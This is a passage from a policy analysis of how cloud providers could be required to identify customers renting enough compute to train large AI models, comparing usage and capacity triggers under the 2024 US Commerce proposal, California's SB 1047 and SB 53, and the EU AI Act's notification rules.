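An established company could probably complete the checks in a few days. Egan and Heim note that it should already have the documents, because its bank asks for the same ones, and software can do the screening quickly. A new company with owners in several countries would take longer. Banks sometimes commission intelligence reports on high-risk customers, and Heim and colleagues think cloud providers may need to do the same when a well-funded customer is trying to hide who it is. Such a report could easily take several weeks. It seems reasonable to plan for ten days in an ordinary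 case and at least 30 in a difficult one.

Comparing these estimates with the length of each run gives the latest point at which an alarm would let the provider finish in time:

| Cluster | 10-day check | 30-day check |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 H100s | 95% of threshold | 84% of threshold |
| 100,000 H100s | 66% of threshold | impossible |
| 16,000 B200s | 88% of threshold | 63% of threshold |
| 100,000 B200s | 22% of threshold | impossible |

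The 50% warning that Egan and Heim suggest leaves enough time for both ordinary and difficult checks on the smaller clusters. It leaves enough time for only an ordinary check on 100,000 H100s, and for neither on 100,000 B200s. On both of these larger clusters, a difficult check would take longer than the entire training run. Unfortunately, difficult checks are likely to involve the customers that a regulator most wants to know about.

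### Would daily readings and earlier alarms be enough?

Providers could add up each customer's chip-hours every night instead of waiting for an invoice. That would cut the delay in noticing an alarm to at most a day, which is about 3% of the run on 100,000 H100s and 8% on 100,000 B200s.

It may soon be possible to detect training itself quickly. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested a method that looks for the regular rhythm of training in a data centre's power draw. On simulated data, it caught at least 96% of training runs when the operator wasn't trying to hide them, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Of eight ways of hiding a run, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step worked, and a day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of those runs. The method has yet to be proven in real data centres, and it doesn't show who the customer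 is or who owns it.

Faster measurement would largely fix the problem with invoices, but the check would take just as long, and the only way to leave more time for it is to start earlier.

Lowering the alarm level brings diminishing gains in warning time and flags many more customers. On 100,000 H100s, moving the alarm from 50% to 10% of the threshold adds almost 12 days of warning. Moving it from 10% to 1% adds less than three, because the total can never exceed the 29 days of the run. A company answering users' questions on 4,000 H100s would reach the 10% level in about ten weeks. At 1%, a customer running only 1,000 H100s would set off the alarm within a month. Each of these customers would face questions about a large training run that it had no plans to start. The provider could clear many of them by looking at the type of workload, but the check would then no longer be as simple as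 reading a number off a bill.

A better alarm would track how fast a customer's total compute use is growing. After one day, the provider could see that a customer was on course to reach 10^26 FLOP in 28 days and start the check immediately. This would give almost as much warning as a meter can, without catching customers who use compute slowly. But the growth rate depends mainly on the number and speed of the chips the customer is running. The provider knew both when it set up the cluster, so this usage trigger is in effect a capacity trigger that goes off a day late.

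Metering has one advantage that the table leaves out. Egan and Heim point out that developers experiment before and during a project, so their total use may be two to four times the compute of the training run. A developer that did its experiments with the same provider might set off an alarm, or even pass the threshold, before the main run began. That would help with established customers, but a new customer, the kind the provider knows least about, might have done its experiments elsewhere.

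The provider could also pause the run when the alarm went off and resume it after the check. That would keep the check from finishing too late, but a 30-day pause would leave 100,000 H100s idle for slightly longer than the training run itself takes. Cutting off access only at the threshold, as in Egan and Heim's appendix, would avoid most of this idle time, but an unverified customer could still use all 10^26 FLOP and complete a run of that size.

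A usage trigger works much better for customers who build up compute slowly. If a customer kept renewing 2,048 H100s through AWS's website, an alarm at 10% of the threshold would leave three and a half years for the check. A usage trigger is therefore a good backup to a check at the contract stage, but a poor substitute for one when a customer rents 100,000 chips at once.

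## The US proposed rule of 2024: identify at account opening, report on knowledge of training

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule for American cloud providers (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, 2024). A provider would have had to identify each foreign customer when the customer opened an account, and report to the government when it knew that a deal with a foreign customer could lead to the training of a large AI model. Neither requirement depended on metered use.

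The proposal carried out two presidential orders with different aims. The identity check comes from Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers anonymously. The reports on AI training come from President Biden's Executive Order 14110. This history explains why the identity check covered foreign customers of any size, from a student renting one small server to a company renting 100,000 chips, and wasn't an enhanced check on large customers.

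### Identity checks when an account opens

Each provider would write its own customer identification program. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, it would collect a name, address, payment details, email address, phone number and IP addresses, and then verify the customer's identity through documents or by other means. If the customer was a company, the provider would also identify anyone who had substantial control over it or owned at least 25% of it. Free trials would count as accounts. The provider would have to question every customer to find out who was foreign, but it would have nothing more to do if the customer and all its owners were US persons.

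The identity check at account opening would come before the provider could tell which customers would want a large cluster, and the proposal didn't require another check when a customer asked for a large cluster. Providers would have to re-verify customers periodically and make them disclose new owners, on a schedule unrelated to how much computing customers bought.

A provider that ran a program to detect and deter abuse of its services could also apply for an exemption from the identity checks. The exemption didn't cover the reports on AI training, so an exempt provider might have had to tell the government the name and owners of a customer whose identity it had never been required to verify.

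### Customers the provider can't verify

The department left it largely to each provider to choose between a hold, a cap and normal service during the check. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a provider's program would have to cover four situations:

- when to refuse to open an account;
- on what terms a customer could use an account while the provider was still trying to verify it, "such as restricted permission or enhanced monitoring";
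- when to close the account, or monitor it more closely, after verification had failed;
- how to help legitimate customers who failed the check or whose information someone had stolen.

The list closely follows the rule that US banks apply to unfinished verification. It is also in tension with another clause in the proposal that would have providers verify foreign customers before opening their accounts. The department asked the public whether providers should be able to grant access before verification succeeded, so it evidently hadn't decided.

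Each year, a provider would have had to tell the department how many foreign customers it hadn't verified, when it had opened each customer's account, how it planned to verify them, and the date it would close each account if it still couldn't.

The provider would pick that date itself, and the department proposed no limit on how much computing an unverified customer could use until then. If a provider allowed 30 days under enhanced monitoring, a customer with 100,000 H100s could complete 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. Few providers would rent that many chips to someone they hadn't verified, if only because of the risk of not being paid, but the proposal wouldn't have prevented it. A cap of, say, a few hundred chips for unverified customers would have closed this gap without delaying most of them.

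### When a report on training was due

The second trigger was "knowledge" of a covered transaction, a term whose definition the department took from US export controls. It included both "positive knowledge that the circumstance exists or is substantially certain to occur" and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". The department could infer awareness from a provider's conscious disregard of known facts or deliberate effort to avoid them.

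The provider had to file its report within 15 calendar days of the covered transaction, or of learning that one had occurred. The department didn't specify which date applies when the two differ. Since a provider had to report only transactions it knew about, the later date is the more natural reading.

Neither date depends on whether training has begun. The department defined a transaction as any transfer of value, "whether proposed or completed". In its first example, a foreign company creates a covered transaction by signing an agreement to train a qualifying model on a US provider's machines. The report would include the run's expected start and completion dates and the estimated number of operations, which suggests that the department expected to receive many reports before training started.

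A deal could also become reportable later. In another example, a US company agrees to train a modest model for a foreign customer, then realises partway through that the model will be more capable than planned. The 15 days would start at that point.

A model would qualify if it met "technical conditions" that the department would set in interpretive rules and update as the technology changed. The conditions might include an amount of training compute, but the proposal gave no number. The definition otherwise depended on whether a model could help with malicious cyber activity, which the department took to include anything from finding software vulnerabilities to generating disinformation. Two industry groups suggested a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the figure in Executive Order 14110. That figure is a reasonable stand-in for estimating what the rule would have done.

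### What "could result in" covers

The proposed rule defined a covered transaction as one that "results or could result in" the training of a qualifying model, and how early a report arrived would have depended mostly on that phrase.

Suppose a foreign company contracts to rent 100,000 H100s for 60 days, starting in ten weeks, and doesn't tell the provider how it will use them. At 40% utilization, the cluster could perform about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, twice the stand-in threshold.

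If "could" means that the chips are capable of training a large model, the provider has to report the contract, because it knows the cluster's capacity even if it has no idea whether the customer will use it that way. The knowledge requirement then makes almost no difference, since every provider knows how many chips it has sold. The duty to report training becomes a duty to report any cluster large enough for it, and the report is due eight weeks before the customer starts.

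If "could" instead requires reason to think this particular customer plans to train such a model, the provider may learn nothing relevant until the chips are running. The table covers the case where the customer starts a 10^26 FLOP run on the first day of the rental and the provider takes the full 15 days to report.

| What gives the provider knowledge | Report due | Training left |
|---|---|---|
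| The contract alone | 55 days before the run starts | All 29 days |
| The customer's explanation on the first day of the run | Day 15 | 14 days |
| A week of monitoring the chips | Day 22 | 7 days |

The proposal supports both readings. The Bureau of Industry and Security introduces the reports as covering transactions that "could allow" a foreign person to train a large model, which suggests that capacity is enough. But in all four of its examples, someone knows more than the size of the cluster. In one, a US company invests in a foreign developer and pays partly in cloud credits. The deal is covered because the investor has reason to believe that the developer intends to use the credits to train a qualifying model. If capacity were enough, the developer's intention wouldn't matter. None of the examples covers the case a regulator would most want settled, in which a customer rents a huge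 cluster without saying what it is for.

The broad reading gives far more warning, but it would also cover many customers who never train a model, such as a foreign company with a three-year contract for 4,000 H100s to answer users' questions.

The department hinted at a compromise when it asked for comments on which "red flags" should create a presumption that a foreign customer was training a qualifying model. If a fast enough cluster had counted as a red flag, providers would have reported large contracts by default, unless the customer gave them good reason to think it was not training such a model. This would have kept most of the warning time without reporting many of the companies that only run finished models.

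### What the government could do with a report

After reporting a customer's training run, the provider could have started the cluster without waiting for an answer. The department's main power under the reporting section was to ask for more information, which the provider would have had another 15 days to supply.

This reporting is slow compared with the fastest runs. If the customer with 100,000 H100s started on the day it signed, a report filed at the deadline would arrive when the run was half finished, and the answers to any follow-up questions would arrive after it ended. With 100,000 B200s, the run would take only 13 days, so even the first report would arrive after it ended. Reports on sales through foreign resellers would take longer still. The reseller had 15 days to report to the provider, and the provider had until 30 days after the transaction to report to the government.

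The department did propose a power to prohibit or restrict accounts for foreign persons who used American cloud services for malicious cyber activity, or for customers in countries where many people did. Under the draft regulation, no provider would have to apply such a measure until 180 days after the decision. A decision made on the first day of the 183-day run on 16,000 H100s would not bind providers until three days before the run ended. The department's introduction to the draft gave 30 days instead, which would still be too late for the larger cluster. The department could also review individual deals under its existing powers over technology transactions, but it set no timetable linking those reviews to the reports.

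### Objections about delay

The department received 522 comments, according to a summary by the law firm Akin, *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). Many industry objections were that the rule would slow sales.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued in *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* that identity checks are still mostly manual. It warned that providers would have to examine documents from around the world in many languages, which could substantially delay new customers. BSA (2024), a software trade group whose members include Microsoft, IBM and Oracle, wanted providers to be able to grant access while they verified a customer. It argued that customers would otherwise go to foreign competitors who could serve them immediately.

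The department thought the burden would be modest. It believed that many providers already collected the information, and it let each provider design a program to suit its own services and risks. It estimated that an employee would need 20 minutes on average to identify a customer and keep the records, and another 20 minutes to report a training deal.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents hosting companies, data centres and other mostly small and medium-sized businesses, called this far too low. It cited a 2022 survey by Fenergo, which sells compliance software, in which banks took 31 to 210 days to complete a customer review and spent $500 to $4,500 on each.

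The two time estimates are hard to compare because the department's is in hours of work and the survey's is in days until completion, which can include weeks of waiting for a customer to send a document. The costs are easier to compare. The department estimated $39 of a manager's time per customer, at $118 an hour. At that rate, the banks' costs would pay for between four and 38 hours of work. That range is more realistic for tracing the owners of an unfamiliar foreign company, though probably not for checking the student with one server.

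If cloud providers' reviews of large customers took as long as the banks' reviews, even planning for a 30-day check would be optimistic.

BSA's request makes sense for small customers, who expect a server within minutes and pose little risk while they wait for approval. The case for it is much weaker when a customer orders 100,000 chips, because that customer will usually wait weeks for its cluster anyway, and the provider can verify it during that time. A rule could easily treat the two differently, but the department proposed no size limit.

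Amazon Web Services also said that the rule could push customers towards foreign providers or less secure machines of their own, and divert resources from more effective measures (Friedman, 2024, *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal*). The Commerce Department had heard a similar warning about restrictions on foreign accounts during a 2021 consultation, and replied that it had tried to minimise costs to US businesses while still carrying out the president's order.

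### Would identity checks catch anyone?

Several of the groups doubted that the checks would work even if they were quick. ITIF pointed out that the people the government most wants to find are the most likely to use stolen payment details, shell companies or verified accounts bought from criminals. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition quoted a presidential advisory committee's 2023 conclusion that identity checks were unlikely to reduce foreign hackers' abuse of American infrastructure. The department conceded that it lacked the data to estimate the benefits in dollars.

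These are strong objections to the part of the rule aimed at hackers, who may need one cheap server for an afternoon and can abandon it when somebody notices. They apply less well to large training runs. A bill for hundreds of millions of dollars is hard to pay with stolen credit cards. A determined government could still use a shell company, but the company would have to be well funded and stay convincing for weeks.

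BSA drew much the same distinction. It agreed that know-your-customer requirements could play an important role in AI policy if they focused on the most capable models, and it asked the department to separate the two halves of the proposal. The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, also asked for the halves to be separated, in a letter by Voci (2024) and a colleague. Separate rules would have made it easier to apply the stricter check to large orders instead of every new foreign account.

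### What providers know about training

The knowledge standard drew the most technical objections. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that providers can't monitor what customers run, so they can't know whether a customer is training an AI model, let alone whether the model meets technical conditions that the department hadn't yet written. Without those conditions, it said, a cautious provider would have to report every deal involving a foreign customer and any kind of AI. ITIF added that providers deliberately don't collect this information because customers regard it as confidential.

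The department expected providers to be able to detect large training runs, since their annual filings would have had to describe the tools they used to do so. According to the research discussed earlier, providers can often recognise these runs from indirect measurements. Only the customer, however, could answer the department's questions about how it protected its model from theft and whether anyone had broken in during the past four years.

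The coalition proposed letting providers rely on what customers certified about their own models. Providers could ask for this in the contract, before training began. This would work well for honest customers, but a dishonest customer would lie. The coalition pointed to a broadcasting rule that lets companies rely on certificates from their suppliers unless they know, or should know, that a certificate is false. Under the same condition, a provider couldn't have accepted a customer's denial that it was training a model if the customer's 100,000 chips showed every sign of a training run.

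### Two proposals for a clearer threshold

The commenters also disliked judging the proposal without a numerical threshold. The coalition argued that the department couldn't lawfully set such an important threshold through interpretive rules without first asking for comments. ITIF expected people to get around any threshold by staying just below it. The department left the number out because the technology was developing fast and Executive Order 14110 had told it to revise the conditions as necessary.

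Voci asked that providers report a foreign customer only if it used a set amount of compute, such as 10^26 FLOP, on export-controlled chips within a limited period, such as three months. He argued that these three criteria were the only ones a provider could normally see. The time limit would exclude companies that pass the threshold slowly by running finished models.

It would also exclude any 10^26 FLOP run that used fewer than about 32,500 H100s at 40% utilization. A faster run of that size would cross the threshold only as it ended. If the provider then had 15 days to report, the government would hear about the model two weeks after it was finished. But Voci overlooks what providers can see in the contract. Applying his three conditions to the compute a customer orders, rather than the compute it has used, would solve the timing problem and still exclude slow users.

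BSA also suggested a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but applied it to what foreign customers were "accessing", and it wanted the customers themselves to report. The provider would only confirm that the customer had notified the government. Commerce took a similar approach in a separate proposal later in 2024, which would have required developers to report their own planned runs. If providers also refused to start a large cluster until they had seen the notice, BSA's version would amount to a hold that the customer could end just by filing it.

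BSA favoured this approach partly because of the Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law. BSA and the Chamber both argued that the act prevents providers from giving customer records to the government without a subpoena, a court order or similar legal process. The department didn't discuss the act in its proposal. The act allows disclosure with the customer's consent, so providers might have been able to write consent into their largest contracts, though doing so for every foreign account would have been harder to justify.

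### What became of the proposal

In April 2024, Akin expected the department to issue a final rule. The department had not issued one when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. The revocation removed the instructions to require reports on AI training and to make foreign resellers verify their customers. Executive Order 13984, which Trump had signed, was unaffected, so the department could still adopt the identity checks. It might also have been able to keep the training reports, because the draft regulation cited Executive Order 13984 and emergency-powers laws as its legal authority, not Executive Order 14110.

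The proposal doesn't appear to have taken effect by late 2026. In December 2026, Microsoft's president was still calling on Washington to make providers screen customers who develop AI, which suggests that no general requirement was in force. The government had addressed cloud access again in its November 2026 rule on restricted chips. That rule has a threshold for the computing power supplied to a customer and doesn't depend on what the provider knows about training.

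## California's SB 1047: checks when a customer's compute would be enough for a large model

California came closer than the federal government to requiring checks on customers who rent enough compute to train a large model. The California Legislature passed Senator Scott Wiener's *Senate Bill No. 1047* at the end of August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Most of the bill covered companies that develop very large AI models, but section 22604 covered companies that rent out compute. Unlike the federal proposal, that section applied to both American and foreign customers and exempted small ones.

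SB 1047 would have imposed duties on the operator of a large cluster if a customer "utilizes" an amount of computing that "would be sufficient" for training a very large model, which the bill called a covered model. A court could have read those words to require the operator to act either before the training run began or on the day it ended.

### Which operators the bill covered

The bill defined a computing cluster as a set of machines suitable for AI training, linked by a data-centre network faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. Legislators didn't specify the numerical precision, so the threshold could mean about 101,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic or half as many in 8-bit arithmetic.

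The threshold applied to all the computing power an operator had on one network, regardless of how much of it a customer rented. A provider with 120,000 linked H100s would have had to check a customer who rented 16,000 of them. A provider with 50,000 would have been exempt under either calculation, even though a customer renting all of them could perform 10^26 FLOP in less than 60 days. The bill also didn't define "operates", so if a reseller leased part of a large provider's cluster, it was unclear which of the two companies had to check the reseller's customers.

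### How much compute is sufficient

A covered model was one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, at average cloud prices. At 40% utilization, 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours, which would cost more than $100 million if each hour cost more than about $1.42. AWS charges over $5 for reserved H100s. If average prices fell below $1.42, customers could use more than 10^26 FLOP before anyone had to check them. A state agency could have changed the compute threshold starting in 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the cost threshold.

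Fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) would also have created a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. If operators had to count fine-tuning as training, the threshold for a check would have been 3 × 10^25 operations for customers who already had a covered model. This is less than a third of the threshold for other customers, and just above the 2.9 × 10^25 operations that a customer can now reserve through AWS's website.

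Operators would also have needed to know how long a customer would have the chips, because even 1,000 H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in eight years. And they would have had to assume a level of utilization. Suppose our company with 16,000 H100s signs a contract for 200 days. Its cluster could perform 1.09 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilization, which is enough for a covered model, but only 8.2 × 10^25 at 30%, which isn't. An operator that cautiously assumed the chips would run at their theoretical peak would have to check anyone who rented this cluster for more than 73 days.

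### When the check would start

Suppose the company signs its contract ten weeks before the cluster is ready, starts training the day it is ready, and reaches 10^26 FLOP 183 days later. The bill's wording suggests three different times for the check.

"Utilizes" could mean that the operator has to wait until the customer has used enough compute to train a covered model. This would be a usage trigger, and the operator would not have to act until the run was ending.

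"Would be sufficient" refers instead to what the customer could do with the machines. The operator would have to act when the company started using its cluster, because 16,000 chips for 200 days are enough to train a large model.

The duties, however, concern a "prospective customer", who isn't using any compute yet. That wording implies that the check is based on how much compute the customer would be able to use and is required before service begins. The operator could start it while negotiating the contract.

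| What starts the check | When the operator acts | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| A prospective customer orders enough compute | Between the contract and the first day of training | 183 to 253 days |
| The customer starts using a large enough cluster | First day of training | 183 days |
| The customer has used enough compute | Day 183 | None |

With 100,000 H100s, a check that began on the first day of training would leave too little time for a difficult case.

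The text as a whole favours a check before service begins. Operators had to assess whether a prospective customer "intends to utilize" the cluster to train a covered model, and there would be little point in assessing this after the customer had used enough compute to do it. The bill explicitly required the assessment before each use by a repeat customer, and it would be strange to check new customers later than repeat ones. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* also took the section to require these procedures before the operator sold that much compute.

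The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, provides some evidence for a later trigger. It described the duties as arising only when a customer uses enough compute to train a covered model. But the committee was largely repeating the bill's own words, and may only have meant that smaller customers were exempt. Legislators could have avoided the ambiguity by writing "before providing" instead of "when a customer utilizes".

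### What the operator had to do

The operator had to adopt written policies and procedures for six tasks:

1. Obtain the customer's identity, business purpose, email address, phone number, and means and source of payment.
2. Assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model.
3. If the customer repeatedly used enough compute for a covered model, validate the original information and repeat the assessment "prior to each utilization".
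4. Keep the IP addresses from which the customer used or administered the machines, with the date and time of each access.
5. Keep appropriate records of these steps for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request.
6. Have the capability to promptly shut down any resources that the customer was using to train or run models.

The third task was originally an annual check. In June 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) set out amendments that replaced it with a check before each use. This was a large improvement, since a customer with 100,000 H100s could complete a dozen runs of 10^26 FLOP in a year. The amendments also corrected the question about intent. Under the earlier version, operators would have asked whether the customer planned to "deploy" a covered model, which a customer could do without training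 one.

But legislators didn't define "each utilization". It could mean each contract, each training job, or even each restart after a hardware failure. Checking customers once per contract or extension would be the most practical, because a developer may run thousands of jobs on one cluster.

The bill was also oddly lenient towards new customers. It explicitly required operators to validate information only for repeat customers. For a first rental, operators had to "obtain" the information, and the only hint that they also had to verify it was a reference to contact details used to verify the customer's identity. Unlike the federal proposal, the bill didn't require operators to find out who owned the customer, so a new shell company could have given its own name and a plausible business purpose without revealing who controlled it.

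It is sensible to ask about intent once a customer's compute would be enough to train a covered model, since the answer helps to rule out companies that only run finished models. But if an operator concluded that a customer did intend to train one, it only had to keep a record. It didn't have to refuse the customer, notify the state or ask for anything else.

Developers had to send the attorney general a safety plan before they started training a covered model, so the attorney general could still have compared operators' records with these plans to find developers who hadn't sent one. But the attorney general would have had to ask for the records, because operators didn't have to send them automatically.

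The fines for operators would have been small. A court could have imposed up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one, with a limit of $10 million for related violations. At AWS's rates, 16,000 H100s bring in about $2 million a day, so the maximum fine for a first violation would equal less than 40 minutes of revenue. The attorney general could also have asked a court to order the operator to comply, which would probably have worried a large provider more.

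### Unfinished checks and the power to shut down

The bill required operators to be able to shut down a customer's resources, but it never told them to use that ability to stop unverified customers from training. It also didn't require them to put a hold or a cap on those customers' use. An operator could have met the shutdown requirement and still let an unverified customer train for all 183 days.

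An early version required the capability only "in the event of an emergency". The June amendments removed those words and added no other condition for using it. Developers had to describe when they would shut down their own models, but operators had no equivalent duty.

The bill also set no deadline for finishing a check. It didn't specify whether a new customer could start in the meantime, or what the operator should do if the customer gave false or incomplete answers. The federal proposal would at least have required providers to write policies for customers they couldn't verify. Under the California bill, an operator could have delayed service, capped it or provided it as normal, as long as its procedures met the duties listed in the bill.

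The phrase "prior to each utilization" implies a brief hold for repeat customers, because the operator couldn't let them start until it had validated their information and assessed their intent. New customers would have faced a similar hold if a court had decided that the first two tasks also came before use. Either hold would have ended when the operator completed the assessment, whatever the result.

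If our company had refused to explain what its 16,000 chips were for, the operator would have failed to obtain a business purpose and risked a fine by serving the company. If the company had instead answered "software research", the operator could have recorded that answer, judged that the company probably intended to train a covered model, and started the cluster on schedule.

### Objections to the customer checks

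Wiener said this section of the bill was meant to help prevent "malicious actors and geopolitical adversaries" from misusing AI, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), a coalition of business groups objected that operators would have to collect personal data, predict what customers intended to do and build a kill switch. It warned that legitimate customers would leave American cloud providers. The Chamber's *Request for Veto* (2024) called the requirements "industry-killing".

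That seems exaggerated. Providers already collect names, payment details and IP addresses, and they can cut off any customer. The bill mainly added the question about intent, the seven-year records and the repeated checks. These applied only to customers whose bills could reach hundreds of millions of dollars. Mowshowitz argued that the requirements were inexpensive and that it made sense to know who was buying this much compute.

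The complaint about predicting intent is stronger. Both of the coalition's letters still quoted the word "deploy" after legislators had changed it to "train", but the complaint applies to either word. An operator can't see a customer's plans, and the bill didn't specify how much investigation would count as an assessment. In practice, the operator could ask the customer and compare the answer with the size and layout of the cluster. A clause protecting operators who did this in good faith would have answered much of the objection.

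The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2024), a civil liberties group, raised the privacy problem in March 2024, when it offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. It worried that officials might demand customer information, or the shutdown of a model with legal uses, without clear limits on when they could.

Legislators partly addressed the concern about information. The final bill let operators require corporate contact details instead of information about individual employees. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* says the attorney general would receive records of the steps operators took, not the customer records themselves. The bill's wording is less definite, because "appropriate records of actions taken" could include the information an operator had collected.

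The concern about shutdowns arguably became stronger because the June amendments removed the reference to emergencies. The final bill didn't explicitly give the attorney general the power to order an operator to shut down a customer, although a court could have issued an injunction for a violation. Customers and operators would have been better off with a short list of who could order a shutdown, on what grounds, and how the customer could appeal.

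Some critics also argued that customer checks were a job for the federal government. Mowshowitz replied that a state rule would change little wherever a federal one already applied. He added that the only federal effort rested on President Biden's executive order, which he gave about an even chance of ending within months. The order was revoked the following January.

### The veto and SB 53

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations needed to develop a model or on the system's actual risks. His summary of the bill mentioned the companies that supply computing power, but he didn't specifically criticise the customer checks.

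His objection is stronger against the rules for developers than against the checks on customers. A developer can test a finished model for dangerous abilities, and a small model may turn out riskier than a large one. A cloud provider checking a customer before training has no model to test, but it knows the size of the order, so a compute threshold is a reasonable way to decide which customers to question.

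A year later, Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the law requires developers of advanced AI to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, creates a way to report serious safety incidents, and protects whistleblowers. It also calls for a public computing cluster, as SB 1047 had.

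SB 53 has no equivalent of section 22604, so it doesn't require cloud providers to identify large customers, ask whether they intend to train a large model, or be able to shut them down. California therefore relies on developers to disclose their own work. If our company trained a model on its 16,000 rented chips and ignored SB 53, that law wouldn't require its cloud provider to notice.

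## Notices based on planned compute: the EU AI Act and a US reporting proposal

Like California's SB 53, the EU's AI Act relies on developers to disclose their own work, but it requires a notice as soon as a developer knows that a model will pass a compute threshold. The US Commerce Department proposed a similar duty in September 2024. Both base the notice on planned compute. Neither requires cloud providers to check their customers, but a provider could similarly ask customers how much compute they plan to use, then compare their answers with their metered usage.

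### When the two weeks start

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is among the most capable. Its developer has extra duties, such as testing the model for serious risks and reporting incidents. (The act calls developers "providers", meaning the companies that make models, not those that rent out chips.) *Article 52*, in the European Commission's official online text, requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold "or it becomes known that it will be met".

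Recital 112, one of the act's explanatory notes, explains that second condition. Training takes a lot of planning, including "the upfront allocation of compute resources", so developers can know before they finish training whether a model will pass the threshold. The case for a capacity trigger also depends on this advance planning.

The recital assumes only that developers know before training ends. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) go further and tell developers to estimate their total compute before the main training run starts. If the estimate passes 10^25 FLOP, the two-week notice period begins. If it doesn't, the developer should keep monitoring its actual and expected compute and notify the Commission if the forecast changes. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement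 on them.

Suppose a developer plans a run of 10^26 FLOP and signs a contract ten weeks before its cluster is ready. The table shows how much training would be left when the notice was due, at 40% utilization.

| When the developer knows | Left on 16,000 H100s | Left on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| When it signs the contract | All 183 days, plus 8 weeks before the start | All 29 days, plus 8 weeks before the start |
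| On the first day of training | 169 days | 15 days |
| When its total passes 10^25 FLOP | 151 days | 12 days |

Even in the last row, some time remains before the run ends, because the threshold is only a tenth of the planned compute. If the developer had planned to stop just above 10^25 FLOP, a notice based on actual use could arrive two weeks after training ended.

The guidelines don't specify whether signing a contract is enough for a developer to "know", but they do say that a notice may be due once the developer can reasonably foresee passing the threshold. A developer that had just reserved 100,000 chips for a training run would find it hard to argue that it couldn't foresee passing it.

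### Estimating compute before a run

The Commission accepts two main methods of estimating training compute. The first is the same chip-based formula that Avellar and Grunewald set out for cloud auditors. The second starts from the model's design. For many language models, training compute is about six times the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) multiplied by the number of tokens (the pieces of text the model learns from). A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A cloud provider can apply the first method to a contract, but it would need the customer's help with the second.

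The developer's estimate should, in its best judgement, be accurate to within 30%. A developer that expects to use 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore use 1.04 × 10^25 and still be within that margin. The Commission counts all operations equally, so a developer can't lower its total by training in 8-bit arithmetic.

Deciding which operations to include is harder. The guidelines include fine-tuning and generating private synthetic data, even data the developer discards. They exclude safety evaluations, failed experiments that contributed only to the staff's knowledge, and training a larger model whose outputs the developer uses to train a smaller one.

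Casper (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, had warned that excluding recomputation and discarded branches would let developers omit substantial amounts of compute. He wanted developers to count and itemise almost everything a project used. The Commission excluded recomputation done to save memory. Its exclusions may be sensible for judging a model's capabilities, but they make the notice hard to compare with a cloud bill, which covers all of this work. Egan and Heim estimate that a developer may use two to four times as much compute in total as the training run does, which suggests how large the difference could be.

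### What happens after a notice

According to the guidelines, the notice should contain the compute estimate, to two significant figures, and an explanation of how the developer reached it. They don't require the notice to identify the cloud provider, the location of the chips or the developer's owners.

The developer doesn't have to wait for a reply before it starts training. It can argue that its model is an exception and shouldn't count as a systemic risk, using forecast test results if the model doesn't exist yet. Its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission agrees but later learns that the information was misleading, it can reverse its decision. The Commission can also fine a developer for failing to notify it, up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

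The duty leaves a large gap in the coverage of dangerous customers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these rules apply to companies that place a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. A company that trains a model for a foreign military and never offers it in Europe would generally have nothing to report.

### The EU duty in practice

The duty took effect on 2 August 2025. Developers that were already training or planning a qualifying model for the EU market had two weeks to notify the European Commission. The Commission couldn't fine anyone for another year. It says that during that year its AI Office received information from developers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them.

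The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. In September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He was answering a question about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, not late notices.

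There appears to be no public count of notices, so outsiders can't tell how many arrived before training started. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but the list wouldn't necessarily show when their developers notified it.

Developers must also publish summaries of their training data, which outsiders can check more easily than notices. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found 39 summaries and judged that another 20 models should have had one. Compliance with the notice requirement, which outsiders can't check, might be no better, although the developers of the largest models are few and well known.

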